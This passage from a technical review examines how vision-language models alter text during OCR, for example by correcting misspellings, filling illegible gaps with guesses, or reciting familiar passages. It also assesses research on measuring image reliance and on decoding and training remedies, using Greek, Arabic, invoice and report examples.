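They first compared the state for the misspelt word with the state for the normal one, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The model has 36 layers, numbered from 0 to 35. Up to layer 12, the similarity was above 0.999, so the misspelling had hardly changed the state. The states began to separate at layer 16. By the last layer, the similarity had fallen to 0.60 for scrambled words, 0.47 for similar-looking letters and 0.32 for random letters.

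The researchers also measured attention to the highlighted word. At layer 4, a scrambled word got 2.14 times as much attention as the normal word. The ratio fell below 1 in the middle layers, then rose to 1.93 at layer 32. They conclude that the model detects the misspelling but fails to act on it.

Finally, the researchers divided the scrambled words into four equal groups by similarity at the last layer. The model rewrote none of the words in the two groups with the lowest similarity, one in the third group and 19 in the group with the highest. They give the rate for the highest group as 4.66%, but that figure is 19 divided by all 408 or so scrambled words. The group had only about 102 words, so its rate was about 19%.

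The researchers interpret this as a mechanism in which the language prior still has a recognisable word to restore if a misspelling barely changes the internal state. That is plausible, but similarity at the last layer is weak evidence for it, because the state there just before the answer largely determines the answer's first token. If the model is about to write "problem" for both "problem" and "prbolem", the two states will be similar *because* the answers are the same. A better test would alter the state at an earlier layer and check whether the answer changed.

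The attention ratios also can't show that the model detected the misspellings in the words it rewrote, because they are averages over all the scrambled words, and the model did not rewrite 95% of those. Of the four groups, the one with the most rewriting had the lowest attention to the highlighted word. That fits Liu and colleagues' finding that hallucination goes with low attention, though the two teams measured attention differently.

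These findings all rest on 20 rewritten words in one small model. Of those, 18 had four to six letters and two had seven. The model rewrote none of the 138 words with eight or more letters, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Two seven-letter words are too few to show where the decline begins, so they don't establish the sharp cutoff between seven and eight letters that the researchers describe. A simpler explanation is that scrambling moves more letters in a long word, so the result looks less like the original.

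### When the answer is another word from the page

In about 4% of the misspelt cases, Qwen3-VL-4B gave an answer unrelated to the highlighted word. Most of these answers were prominent words from elsewhere on the page, and the researchers call this context leakage. In an article about disruptive innovation, the highlighted word was a misspelling of "Leonardo" and the model answered "innovation". In a listing of audiobooks about the keto diet, it answered "keto" for a misspelling of "health". These answers stayed the same however the researchers altered the word, so the model was probably not using the letters it could still recognise.

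The researchers see leakage and rewriting as stages of one process, in which the model restores a slightly damaged word but falls back on the subject of the page when the damage is worse. This is doubtful, because the model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of the *normal* words used as a control, compared with 3.8% to 4.0% of the misspelt ones. Misspelling explains at most a small part of these errors. Perhaps the model often failed to find the highlighted word and named the subject of the page instead.

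That would still be relevant to stereotyped passages, because it shows the model answering from the subject matter when it lacks the specific word. But the experiment asked for one word at a time, so it can't show how often leakage happens when a model transcribes a whole page.

### A small misspelling in a helpful scene

FaithC4 changes most letters of the words it alters, whereas typing mistakes usually change one or two. In *When VLMs Trust Context*, Cheng, Wu and Chang (2026) placed small misspellings in scenes that suggest the normal word, such as "dolphiin" on a sign beside a dolphin. An image generator produced 781 such scenes, each with a red box around the misspelt word. The researchers accepted a scene only if the misspelling was read correctly from the cropped word alone. They then asked 15 models to give only the text in the box.

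Every model rewrote some of the words, from 8.5% of all the misspelt words for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 58.5% for InternVL3-38B. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote 11.0%, though it had rewritten nothing in FaithC4's scrambled text. Its success there evidently depended on the misspellings looking very different from real words.

Word length had the opposite effect from the one in the highlighting experiment. Rewriting rose from 14% when the normal word had four or five letters to 45% when it had ten or more. One wrong letter changes the look of a ten-letter word much less than that of a four-letter word. Both results make sense if overall resemblance to the normal word is what matters.

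Newer models did somewhat better than older ones in the same family. GPT-5.2 rewrote 29.6% of the words and GPT-5.5 rewrote 19.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrote 9.0%, slightly fewer than Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 12.2%. The test did not include Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, two of the models that read Rashi type well in November 2026.

Cheng and colleagues also changed the pictures to find out what caused the rewriting. They covered everything outside the red box in grey, cropped the picture to the box, or blurred the word. The table gives the percentage of words that each model rewrote:

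| Model | Full scene | Scene in grey | Crop | Full scene, word blurred | Scene in grey, word blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 18.4 | 10.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.2 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 22.7 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 5.6 | 45.3 | 20.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B Thinking | 44.4 | 24.3 | 7.6 | 51.5 | 25.6 |

This helps answer the question that the swapped countries in the Uruguayan files left open. Covering the surroundings in grey did not change the word's size or pixels, yet rewriting fell by 45% to 79%. So the models had been able to read many of the words they changed, and the surroundings were the deciding factor. Cropping, which also enlarged small words, reduced rewriting much further for Qwen and GPT-5.2, so these two models had probably lacked visual detail as well. Blurring made rewriting more common with or without the scene, as Bayes' rule predicts.

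Grey surroundings can also increase rewriting. In a separate set of 150 pictures, they raised the rewriting rate of one Qwen model from 8% to 25% and of another from 17% to 37%. The researchers don't explain why. The same set allows a fairer test of the effect of context, because it places an identical patch of text in two complete scenes. Averaged over 11 models, the rewriting rate was 11.2% where the scene suggested the normal word and 6.9% where the text looked like an identifier.

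Some of this "rewriting" may be misreading. One picture of a leopard has the label "ieopard", and a model that mistakes the "i" for an "l" will write "leopard" even without the influence of its language prior. Models rewrote 60% of the words in which an "i" had replaced an "l" or vice versa, compared with 37% for other pairs of similar letters. But only 31 pictures had this substitution, so it can't account for most of the effect.

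Small misspellings cause trouble on document pages too. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a report on a document VLM, introduced CHAOS-Bench, a benchmark of 500 pages from academic papers. *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026) describes each page as having two or three words with one altered character. A Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters copied only 4% of these words correctly. A model of the same size and family lost less than one point of WER on FaithC4's scrambled words. The two scores aren't directly comparable, because the academic pages are more complex and CHAOS-Bench also counts skipped words as errors. Still, FaithC4 may well understate how often models correct the mistakes people actually make.

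### A long report and some schoolwork

Real documents contain far fewer misspellings than these tests. DAISY, an organisation that promotes accessible publishing, used Gemini 3.5 Flash to convert a 317-page Canadian report on the April 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. It compared about 70,000 words of the output with the text stored in the PDF, and 3.34% of the words differed.

Most of these differences were not Gemini's mistakes. Gemini had transcribed the printed page correctly where the stored text had hyphens in the middle of words ("estab-lished") or small letters in place of some capitals ("COvID-19"). A blind person using a screen reader would have heard those faults. DAISY's breakdown is incomplete, since the faults it lists add up to about 660 and 3.34% of 70,000 is more than 2,300. But DAISY checked every apparent change by Gemini against the printed page, and only four were real.

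Gemini corrected "theme" to "them" and "came" to "come", changed one letter in *Mi'kmag'ki*, the name of an Indigenous homeland, and turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". Four changes in 70,000 words is an excellent result for most purposes, but it is limited evidence of how Gemini treats misspellings, because the report has so few. Another tool, Marker, corrected four printed mistakes in every run, so the report contains at least four, of which Gemini corrected two.

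Several other tools that use language models changed facts. Marker turned "denturist", a person who makes dentures, into "dentist" in all seven runs. Mistral OCR wrote "Portuguese" for Portapique, the community where the shootings began, in all five of its runs. Equalify Reflow, which uses Claude to edit the text, changed Highway 4 to Highway 2 in one run and "reading" about the shootings to "hearing" about them in another. Once DAISY had switched on French as well as English, ABBYY FineReader, a traditional system, made only one mistake, writing "Utoya" for "Utøya".

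DAISY left out tables and paragraphs shorter than 100 characters, so its count omits the short lists in which models had added names to the Uruguayan files.

In schoolwork, the mistakes are often the most important part of the page. *OmniHandwritingOCR* (Guo, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) collects handwriting from more than 6,000 mathematics answer sheets and keeps the students' misspellings and miscopied numbers in its reference transcriptions. The paper shows examples in which Qwen2.5-VL-72B and InternVL3-78B corrected these errors, but doesn't report how often this happened. A marking system that used the corrected transcriptions could give credit for answers that the student got wrong.

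### Asking for an exact copy

The obvious remedy is to tell the model not to correct anything. The Amazon team tried this with two small Qwen models, warning them that the page might contain typos, scrambled words or random letters. The instruction reduced the increase in WER from scrambling from 2.04 to 1.07 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and from 1.48 to 1.04 points for Qwen3.5-4B. This experiment started from lower error rates than the main one.

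It also made the models slightly worse on normal pages. Qwen3-VL-4B's WER there rose from 0.29% to 0.66%, so on a page with few misspellings the instruction could do more harm than good. The cost is 0.37 points, and the benefit is 0.97 points when 7.3% of the words are scrambled. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number of misspellings, the two are equal at:

7.3% × 0.37 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 2.8% of words

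That is about 17 misspellings on a 600-word page, far more than most printed documents contain. The estimate is rough because part of the increase in WER on normal pages may have been chance. WER returned to 0.29% when the team also turned on thinking, even though the model wrote no reasoning. An archive might also accept a few extra visible errors in exchange for fewer invisible corrections.

DAISY's longer instruction told Gemini to copy the text character for character, however wrong it looked. Over five runs, Gemini made between zero and two changes per run instead of four, and the changes varied between runs. DAISY reports that no run altered a name or a place, but its own list includes two further respellings of Mi'kmaq names. Gardella and colleagues also told their models to preserve spelling, but *avejas* was still corrected.

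Models may rewrite more often when they reason before answering. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL models that reason with versions that don't. At 8 billion parameters, the reasoning version rewrote 37.9% of words, compared with 19.5% for the other version. At 32 billion, the figures were 44.4% and 27.5%. The largest pair showed no difference. Given "uher", the smallest reasoning model repeated the string, generated text doubting it and then answered "usher". The two versions also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

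Comparing several models catches many corrections but not all. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer for 474 of Cheng's 781 words. Of those shared answers, 18 were wrong, 16 of them because the models had rewritten the word. Requiring a fourth model to agree removed 165 correct answers from the shared set and none of the wrong ones.

### Training a model to copy mistakes

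Models can learn to preserve misspellings if training rewards it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving OCR Faithfulness via Gated and Attenuated On-Policy Distillation*, trained small Qwen models on 14,400 pages, two fifths of which contained altered words. During training, the model transcribed each page several times. For altered pages, the score combined overall accuracy with the share of altered words copied exactly. Training then made the higher-scoring transcriptions more likely.

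A second model, which has the correct transcription but not the image, acts as a teacher by indicating which token should come next at each point in the student's attempt. Wang and colleagues found that this guidance helped at first but did more harm than good once the student could read well. They therefore reduce the teacher's influence as the scores rise, and switch it off for any page where one attempt is nearly perfect.

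These are the results on CHAOS-Bench for the Qwen3.5 model that began at 4%:

| Training | Altered words copied correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0% |
| Imitating correct transcriptions | 37.6% |
| Rewarding the better attempts | 51.5% |
| Rewards and a fading teacher | 59.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the training pages and the rewards, and the teacher added about eight points. The model's score for reading ordinary documents also rose, from 80.1 to 91.2, so becoming more faithful did not reduce its general accuracy. On another test, which puts errors into familiar passages, the share of errors that the model corrected fell from 14.9% to 3.4%.

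Changing the vision encoder helped less. Training MonkeyOCRv2's encoder to reconstruct the page image, which had improved its reading of scrambled text, added 2.6 points on CHAOS-Bench. Even after Wang and colleagues' full training, their model failed to reproduce two in five of the altered words. The errors in its training pages and tests were artificial, so how it would handle a Uruguayan typist's spelling is unknown.

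## Greek and Arabic editions: measuring whether the image was used

When a model copies "prbolem" as "problem", the misspelling on the page shows that the model changed the word. Ordinary pages rarely contain such a clue. A fluent wrong word may come from the model's language prior or from misreading the letters on the page, and the output looks the same either way. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these causes in *Reading or Guessing?* by calculating how much the image contributed to each token.

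### Image gain

The method runs the model twice over a transcription that it has already written. On one run the model has the page image, and on the other it has only the prompt and the earlier text. Each time, the software records the probability of every token in the transcription. Image gain is the difference between the two results, on a logarithmic scale:

image gain = log p(token | image, earlier text) − log p(token | earlier text)

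The gain is positive if the image made the token more probable, negative if it made the token less probable, and zero if it had no effect on the probability.

In an invented example, a page has "Jerusalem plumbers" in one line and "sold his horse" in another. The model writes "pilgrims" and "house", each with a probability of 0.60. Without the image, the probabilities would have been 0.50 and 0.05. With natural logarithms, this gives:

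"pilgrims": log (0.60 ÷ 0.50) = log 1.2 ≈ 0.18

"house": log (0.60 ÷ 0.05) = log 12 ≈ 2.48

"Pilgrims" and "house" are both wrong, though they fit their sentences and the model was equally confident of them. The page image barely raised the probability of "pilgrims", but it made "house" 12 times as likely, probably because the model read most of the letters in "horse" and mistook one of them.

The idea comes from *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024), in which Favero, Zancato and colleagues compared a model's predictions with and without a photograph. They warn that a low value does not prove hallucination. For example, a model can correctly complete "Peanut bu" as "Peanut butter" without the image. A low value also does not prove that the model ignored legible print. The print may be too blurred to favour any word, in which case the value will be near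 zero however well the model uses the image.

A high gain can mislead too. Suppose that without the image "pilgrims" has a probability of 0.10 and "plumbers" 0.002, with thousands of other words sharing the rest. The blurred image rules out the other words by their length and first letter, and it favours "plumbers" over "pilgrims" by 5 to 1. The prior favours "pilgrims" by 50 to 1, so "pilgrims" wins by 10 to 1:

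| Word | Probability without image | Probability with image | Image gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| pilgrims | 0.10 | 0.91 | 2.2 |
| plumbers | 0.002 | 0.09 | 3.8 |

Here the model used the image to rule out nearly every word in the language, and its prior then determined which of the last two it wrote. Karamolegkou and colleagues report the gain only for tokens that the model wrote, so their figures would include the gain of 2.2 but not the gain of 3.8.

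### Five VLMs and two traditional systems

The Greek part of the study uses 90 scanned pages from 30 critical editions. In a critical edition, an editor reconstructs an ancient text from manuscripts that differ and prints the variant readings in notes. The pages are dense, with accents and breathing marks on the Greek, notes in Latin, and numbers in the margins. The Arabic part uses about 3,200 images of single lines of text.

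The five VLMs were LightOnOCR, DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR 2, which specialise in documents, and two sizes of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL. The traditional systems were Tesseract and Kraken, a recogniser that many humanities projects use. Kraken had an advantage on the Greek scans because it had been trained on editions of the same kind and was given the correct position of every line.

LightOnOCR and Kraken both had a median character error rate (CER) of 4.1% per page in Greek. But Kraken transcribed 53.4% of the lines perfectly and LightOnOCR only 27.3%, so a proofreader would have more lines to correct with LightOnOCR. In Arabic, Kraken had a median CER of 3.1% per line, compared with 10.8% for olmOCR 2, the best of the VLMs.

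The researchers describe the VLMs' wrong words as fluent, which is true only in comparison with Kraken's and Tesseract's. When a VLM got the letters of a word wrong, the result was a real word 27.2% of the time in Greek and 44.5% in Arabic, compared with 17.1% and 21.9% for Kraken and 21.2% and 34.3% for Tesseract. So most of the VLMs' wrong words were not in the researchers' word lists, although the Greek list has only about 20,000 forms and must lack many rare ones. In Greek, the VLMs' most common mistakes were in accents and similar marks, which made up 37% to 57% of their errors.

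### Scrambled letters and scrambled words

To test whether the models relied on familiar spelling, Karamolegkou and colleagues altered Greek and Arabic texts before typesetting them. They shuffled either whole words or the letters within words, to varying degrees. In the most extreme letter test, they shuffled all the letters across a sentence and kept only the word lengths.

In Greek, this harshest version raised the CER by 12 to 68 percentage points for the VLMs, but by only 3 to 6 points for the traditional systems. In Arabic, too, every VLM lost more accuracy than Tesseract and Kraken. Arabic letters change shape according to their neighbours, so scrambling them also changes their appearance. The researchers measured these shape changes and found that they did not consistently predict the loss of accuracy.

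Scrambling the word order did much less harm. In Greek, it raised the VLMs' CER by about 5 points at most and hardly affected the traditional systems. The researchers infer that the prior acts mainly on spelling. That may hold only for clear print like theirs, where a model can read each word without help from the words around it. On a blurred page, the words the model has already written could matter much more.

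Knowledge of Greek can't fully explain these losses. The larger Qwen3-VL presumably knows more Greek than the smaller one, yet scrambled letters harmed it much less. Some of the loss may also come from unfamiliar letter sequences, as with DeepSeek-OCR's random strings. The researchers recognise this problem and use image gain to resolve it.

### Which wrong words came from the image

They could calculate image gain for only three of the VLMs, because the method needs a model's probabilities both with and without the image. They then compared two kinds of mistake. In a perceptual error, the model writes the right letter with the wrong accent or in a variant form. In a whole-word substitution, it writes a different word in the same script. These are the median gains:

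| Model | Greek, perceptual | Greek, whole word | Arabic, perceptual | Arabic, whole word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| olmOCR 2 | 1.40 | 0.17 | 4.44 | 3.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.30 | 1.97 | 3.46 | 2.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 1.88 | 2.04 | 2.31 | 1.48 |

In Greek, the image made olmOCR's typical whole-word substitution only about 1.2 times as probable, compared with about four times for its perceptual errors. We would expect this from a model that fills in words from context. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the image instead made whole-word substitutions about seven times as probable, a larger increase than for its perceptual errors.

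Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong Greek words depended heavily on the image, so it is too simple to say that a VLM writes the wrong word because it ignores the image. The language prior may still have contributed. As in the example of the plumbers, the image may have narrowed the options to a few similar words, with the prior determining which one the model wrote. The whole-word category also seems to include words in which the model misread a single letter, and these would naturally have a high gain.

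The evidence about olmOCR is weaker than the medians suggest. When the researchers compared the two kinds of error within the same page, the difference shrank from 1.23 to 0.31. Its p-value was 0.031, which isn't very convincing when three models were tested. Qwen3-VL-8B had a difference of 0.68 in the opposite direction (p < 0.001). The contrast between olmOCR and Qwen disappears in Arabic, where whole-word substitutions had the lower median gain in all three models, so the researchers treat it as a finding about Greek alone.

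The paper also links olmOCR's result to its specialisation in OCR. Its developers built it by further training Qwen2.5-VL on documents, but the study did not include that original model. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the extra training weakened olmOCR's use of the image or Qwen2.5-VL already had the same weakness.

An archive could not use low image gain to detect invented words. Qwen3-VL-8B's correct Greek tokens had a median gain of only 0.45, lower than that of either kind of error, because context already made many of them easy to predict. A threshold set to catch olmOCR's substitutions would constantly flag correct text.

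Mistakes that mix scripts show that the gain has to be interpreted differently depending on the language. When the models put Latin letters into Greek words, the median gain was between 4.10 and 5.67, the highest of any category. Many Greek and Latin letters look alike, so these mistakes are probably ordinary misreading. When the models put Latin letters into Arabic text, the gain was between 0.16 and 1.41, the lowest of any category. Few Arabic letters resemble Latin ones, so these mistakes are very unlikely to have come from the image.

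### Reciting a familiar text

A model's dependence on the image can also change within a single output. Favero and colleagues measured this in photo captions by LLaVA, an early open VLM. As a caption grew longer, the image had less effect on the next word, and the model more often named objects that weren't in the photograph.

In a caption, some of this decline is harmless. Once the model has written that the photograph shows a kitchen, the text makes a stove likely. A transcription is different, because each new line has words that the earlier lines do not contain. Yao, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, nevertheless found that reliance on the image also fell significantly in OCR as the output grew.

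They attribute the resulting errors to recitation. When a model recognises a familiar text, it tends to continue from memory instead of reading the page. Yao and colleagues built GlitchText, a set of test items, to study this. Recitation causes no visible errors when the page matches the version the model remembers, as in the "eye for an eye" law that Gemini transcribed correctly. But scholars consult critical editions partly to see where one text departs from another, and a model that recites the best-known version of a line of Plato would leave out the difference the editor had recorded.

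A model may rely less on the image further down a page because the text becomes easier to predict, not because it reads less carefully. By the end of the page, it has seen the author's subject, vocabulary and favourite phrases, so it can more easily predict the correct words without the image. Placing the same altered words near the top of some pages and near the bottom of others would help separate the two explanations. If models changed more of them back to the expected words near the bottom, the decline would be a real fault.

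Yao and colleagues also use the name PAR for their proposed remedy, which needs no training and has two steps. The first, positional perturbation, disrupts how the model tracks word order. Many language models record a token's position by rotating parts of its vector by an angle that depends on it. PAR adds a structured disturbance to these angles. This presumably makes it harder for the model to continue a memorised sequence, because doing so depends on the exact order of the preceding words.

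The second step, foveal attention recycling, is named after the fovea, the part of the eye with the sharpest vision. The software looks for signs that the model is overconfident because of its language prior, then shifts attention from elsewhere to the important parts of the image. Yao and colleagues report that PAR reduced CER by 12%, that it helped most on long inputs, and that performance on standard benchmarks did not suffer. If the 12% is a relative reduction, a CER of 5% would fall to 4.4%, which is useful but leaves most of the errors in place.

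### Giving the image more weight

Two older methods use the model's predictions instead of its attention. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, noticed that adding noise to a picture makes a model more likely to predict what is typical. As they added more noise to a picture of a black banana, "black" became less probable and the models' predictions shifted towards "yellow" and "green".

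Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) therefore computes the next token twice, from the clean image and from a noisy copy, and subtracts part of the noisy result. It works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

VCD score = (1 + α) × logit with clean image − α × logit with noisy image

The number α sets the strength of the correction. Subtraction alone could promote absurd tokens that happen to score very badly on the noisy copy, so VCD considers only tokens that have at least a set share, usually a tenth, of the top token's probability with the clean image. In transcription, this cutoff can exclude the correct word. In the example above, "plumbers" has exactly a tenth of the probability of "pilgrims" and only just qualifies. If the prior against it were any stronger, VCD could not choose it.

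M3ID, the method that Favero and colleagues propose, leaves the image out altogether instead of adding noise:

M3ID score = (1 + w) × log p(token | image, earlier text) − w × log p(token | earlier text)

The weight w grows with the length of the output, to counter the fading influence of the image. One can rearrange the formula to show its connection with image gain:

M3ID score = log p(token | earlier text) + (1 + w) × image gain

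In terms of Bayes' rule, M3ID counts the visual evidence 1 + w times. In the plumbers example, the odds for "pilgrims" become 50 ÷ 5^(1 + w):

| Weight w | Odds for "pilgrims" over "plumbers" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 to 1 |

Only the largest weight in the table makes the model write "plumbers". But at that weight the model would follow the blurred print on every page. On the 51 blurred Jerusalem pages described earlier, it would make eight or nine mistakes instead of one. Favero and colleagues limit such mistakes by switching the correction off when the model is very confident. This helps with obvious words, but a model can also be very confident of a wrong word.

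*CRoPS* (2026) derives another limit from M3ID's formula. M3ID can strengthen a weak influence from the image only while the predictions with and without the image still differ. Once they become the same, the gain and the correction are both zero, whatever the weight.

### Results that reverse between scripts

Karamolegkou and colleagues tried both methods on the three models for which they could calculate image gain. The table shows the change in median CER in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements. An asterisk marks a result that could be due to chance:

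| Model | VCD, Greek | VCD, Arabic | M3ID, Greek | M3ID, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25* | −2.95 | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13* | −0.50 | −1.73 | +2.91 |
| olmOCR 2 | +1.31 | +0.55* | +2.30* | not complete |

For the Qwen models, M3ID helped in Greek but hurt in Arabic, while VCD helped in Arabic and made no clear difference in Greek. The Greek test used whole pages and the Arabic test used single lines, so these differences may come from the amount of earlier text rather than the script.

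The improvement in Greek also needs some caution. The researchers forbade the model to repeat any sequence of three tokens, both with M3ID and in the version without the correction that they compared it with. This is a fair test of the correction, but it doesn't show that M3ID beats the model's normal output, because real pages do repeat short sequences and the rule could itself cause mistakes. The researchers also capped w at 0.5, a value it reaches after about 20 tokens, so for nearly all of a page the weight was constant and too low to fix the plumbers example.

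The most surprising result is that VCD made 79 of olmOCR's 90 pages worse and improved only nine. OlmOCR's Greek errors had looked the most like guesses from context, so the extra weight VCD puts on the image should have helped it most. Perhaps olmOCR had low image gain on those words because they were unclear in the image, which would have left VCD little evidence to amplify. The researchers had reduced each page to about one megapixel, so running the same pages at a higher resolution would be a simple test.

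Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, give a general reason why such methods can backfire. Contrastive decoding raises every token that the clean image favours over the degraded version, whether or not the token is right. It therefore helps only when the right token gains more than the wrong one:

change in the right token's lead = α × (gain of right token − gain of wrong token)

The study measured both gains on 2,000 photographs, asking models to pick the object that was present from five options. With one version of LLaVA, VCD raised the right answer relative to the wrong ones in only 41.6% of cases, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Tripling VCD's strength lowered accuracy to 63.3%. A method that used the model's attention to build the contrast raised the right answer relative to the wrong ones in 98.3% of cases and increased accuracy to 83.1%. Measuring the gain of both the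 right word and the wrong one on the Greek and Arabic pages might explain the reversals there.

VCD's early success is also less impressive than it seemed. Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, found that on yes-or-no questions about photographs, VCD mainly pushed models towards "Yes". Accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6% on one set of questions, where the model had said "No" too often, but fell from 80.9% to 78.0% on another, where it already said "Yes" too often. Transcription doesn't involve yes-or-no answers, so the objection doesn't apply directly, but the finding removes much of the reason to expect VCD to improve grounding.

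Simply restricting the model to the right alphabet did far worse. Karamolegkou and colleagues blocked every token with characters outside the expected script, and the median CER in Greek rose by 12.0 to 74.7 points. One reason may be that little of a model's vocabulary is Greek. The rule left Qwen3-VL-2B with 769 usable tokens in Greek and 4,197 in Arabic, where it made almost no difference.

Changing the decoder may work better. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* reports no clear improvement on the rarest letter combinations from any of 16 remedies that kept the token-by-token decoder. A recogniser that labels columns of the image, as Shi and colleagues' system does, scored 2.5 points higher than PARSeq. The difference is only about 12 of the 474 pictures, and the two systems also differ in other ways.

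Another option is to change what the model learns. *HisDoc-OCR*, a system for historical Chinese documents, gives extra weight during training to the first appearance of each character. Later appearances are easier to predict from the preceding text, so first appearances should teach the model more about using the image.

### Correcting the text afterwards

Many projects clean up OCR output by passing it to a language model. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen3-VL-8B each transcription and three example corrections, but not the page image. In Greek, the median CER fell clearly for four of the seven systems, by between 0.28 and 0.90 points. In Arabic, it rose clearly for six of the seven. The correction did the most damage to Kraken's transcriptions, which had been the best in Arabic. It improved 185 lines and made 2,298 worse.

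A corrector that has only the text must rely on its language prior. It can turn "plumbcrs" into "plumbers" because only one likely word is close to the damaged one. But it would leave "Jerusalem pilgrims prayed at the holy places" unchanged, because the sentence is already probable and only the page shows that it is wrong. Text-only correction can therefore lower the error rate without making the transcription depend more on the image.

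Correction can also make errors harder to find. If a traditional recogniser misreads "Pereira" as "Perelra", the mistake is visible, but a corrector may change it to "Ferreira", which is wrong but looks plausible. Correctors also tend to remove odd spellings that appear in the document itself.

Giving the model the image along with the transcript does not necessarily solve the problem. In *The Legal OCR Trust Gap*, Mahfouz gave two VLMs both the page image and an OCR transcript and asked them questions about commercial contracts. The transcript raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 10.6 points. When Mahfouz changed three characters in the transcript's numerical clauses, the gain was still 10.1 points, and the other model's results were just as stable. Mahfouz concludes that the models treated even an altered transcript as authoritative, though the similar scores could also mean that the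 changes seldom affected the answers. However, on the questions that Qwen had answered correctly from the image alone, adding the transcript lowered accuracy by 8.5 points.

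## Damaged invoices, identity cards and prescriptions: guessing or admitting a gap

Giving the image more weight can help only if the image contains the answer. When glare hides a digit on an identity card or a tear removes part of an invoice, a faithful transcription must leave a gap, but VLMs rarely leave one. In the Uruguayan files, most of the VLMs that Gardella and colleagues compared filled an unreadable patch with words, although the prompt allowed them to write *ilegible*.

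### Why a guess pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare language models to students in an exam. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI. Most tests of language models, they point out, give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. With a 30% chance of being right, a guess then earns on average:

0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points

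A blank earns nothing, so even a poor guess is worth making. If a wrong answer costs a point, the same guess loses on average:

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4 points

Under this rule, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. If a wrong answer loses c points, that threshold is c ÷ (1 + c), so a nine-point penalty would raise it to 90%.

Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 of 100 questions. One leaves the other 30 blank, while the second guesses and gets nine right. The guesser wins by 79 points to 70 if wrong answers carry no penalty, but loses by 58 to 70 if each one loses a point. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring because, they argue, a few extra tests for hallucination can't outweigh the many that reward guessing.

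The usual measures of transcription also favour guessing. Suppose that a stain covers the name Pereira. These are the edits needed to correct three possible outputs:

| Output | Character edits |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 |
| ilegible | 7 |
| Ferreira | 2 |

The false name gets the best character error rate (CER). Even a completely different name scores no worse than a gap if it is no longer than the real one, because each wrong letter counts as one substitution and each missing letter as one deletion. The word error rate (WER) is the same for all three outputs, so a gap never scores better than a guess of the right length on either measure.

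### What the exam comparison leaves out

A model can also guess without any reward for guessing. Suppose one digit of a price is hidden, and the model gives "4" a probability of 13%, the other nine digits 86% between them, and a mark for an illegible character 1%. These probabilities might fairly reflect what the model has learned, since transcriptions in its training data seldom contain such marks. But the software has to output a token, and if it picks the most probable one, it writes "4", which will be wrong about 87% of the time.

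Kalai and colleagues' argument allows for this because it has two parts. The first concerns pretraining, when a model learns from a large body of text before any exam. They prove that even if this text were error-free, a well-trained model would make errors about facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. A hidden digit resembles a birthday because the surrounding text often gives no clue to it. The second part is the exam argument, which they use to explain why later training fails to remove the habit.

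The more serious objection is that a change in scoring can only help a model that has some usable sign of its own uncertainty. The evidence on this is mixed. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of questions about text in photographs and video, found such signs in the models' internal states even where the outputs did not show them. It trained small classifiers on those states to decide when a model should decline to answer, and they decided correctly 82.5% of the time on average. But *Know What You do Not Know* tested three VLMs on corrupted images and found that their estimates of their own uncertainty got worse as the damage increased, which is when a reader would most need them.

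Telling models to abstain when unsure also has mixed results. In *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, it helped a great deal with everyday photographs but not in specialised fields. If models guessed only because scoring rewards it, the instruction should have helped in both.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another explanation, training on human ratings, because people often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. This preference encourages guessing, as exam scoring does, and could easily add to its effect. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The proof matters less here, since a model can always leave a gap where it can't read.

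Training examples also matter. olmOCR 2 hallucinated on blank pages because its training data had none. A model probably needs both examples of gaps and a scoring method that doesn't penalize it for admitting them.

### Hidden characters on labels, receipts and cards

*Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces KIE-HVQA, a benchmark that rewards models for admitting gaps. It has 400 test questions about damaged documents and 2,000 training examples. The test uses 100 questions from OCRBench, an older benchmark, as well as photographs of receipts and 200 templates for identity cards and other documents. GPT-4o generated the templates and the fictional details on them. The researchers also mention prescriptions, such as one with a legible dose unit but an illegible frequency, though they give no separate scores for prescriptions or invoices.

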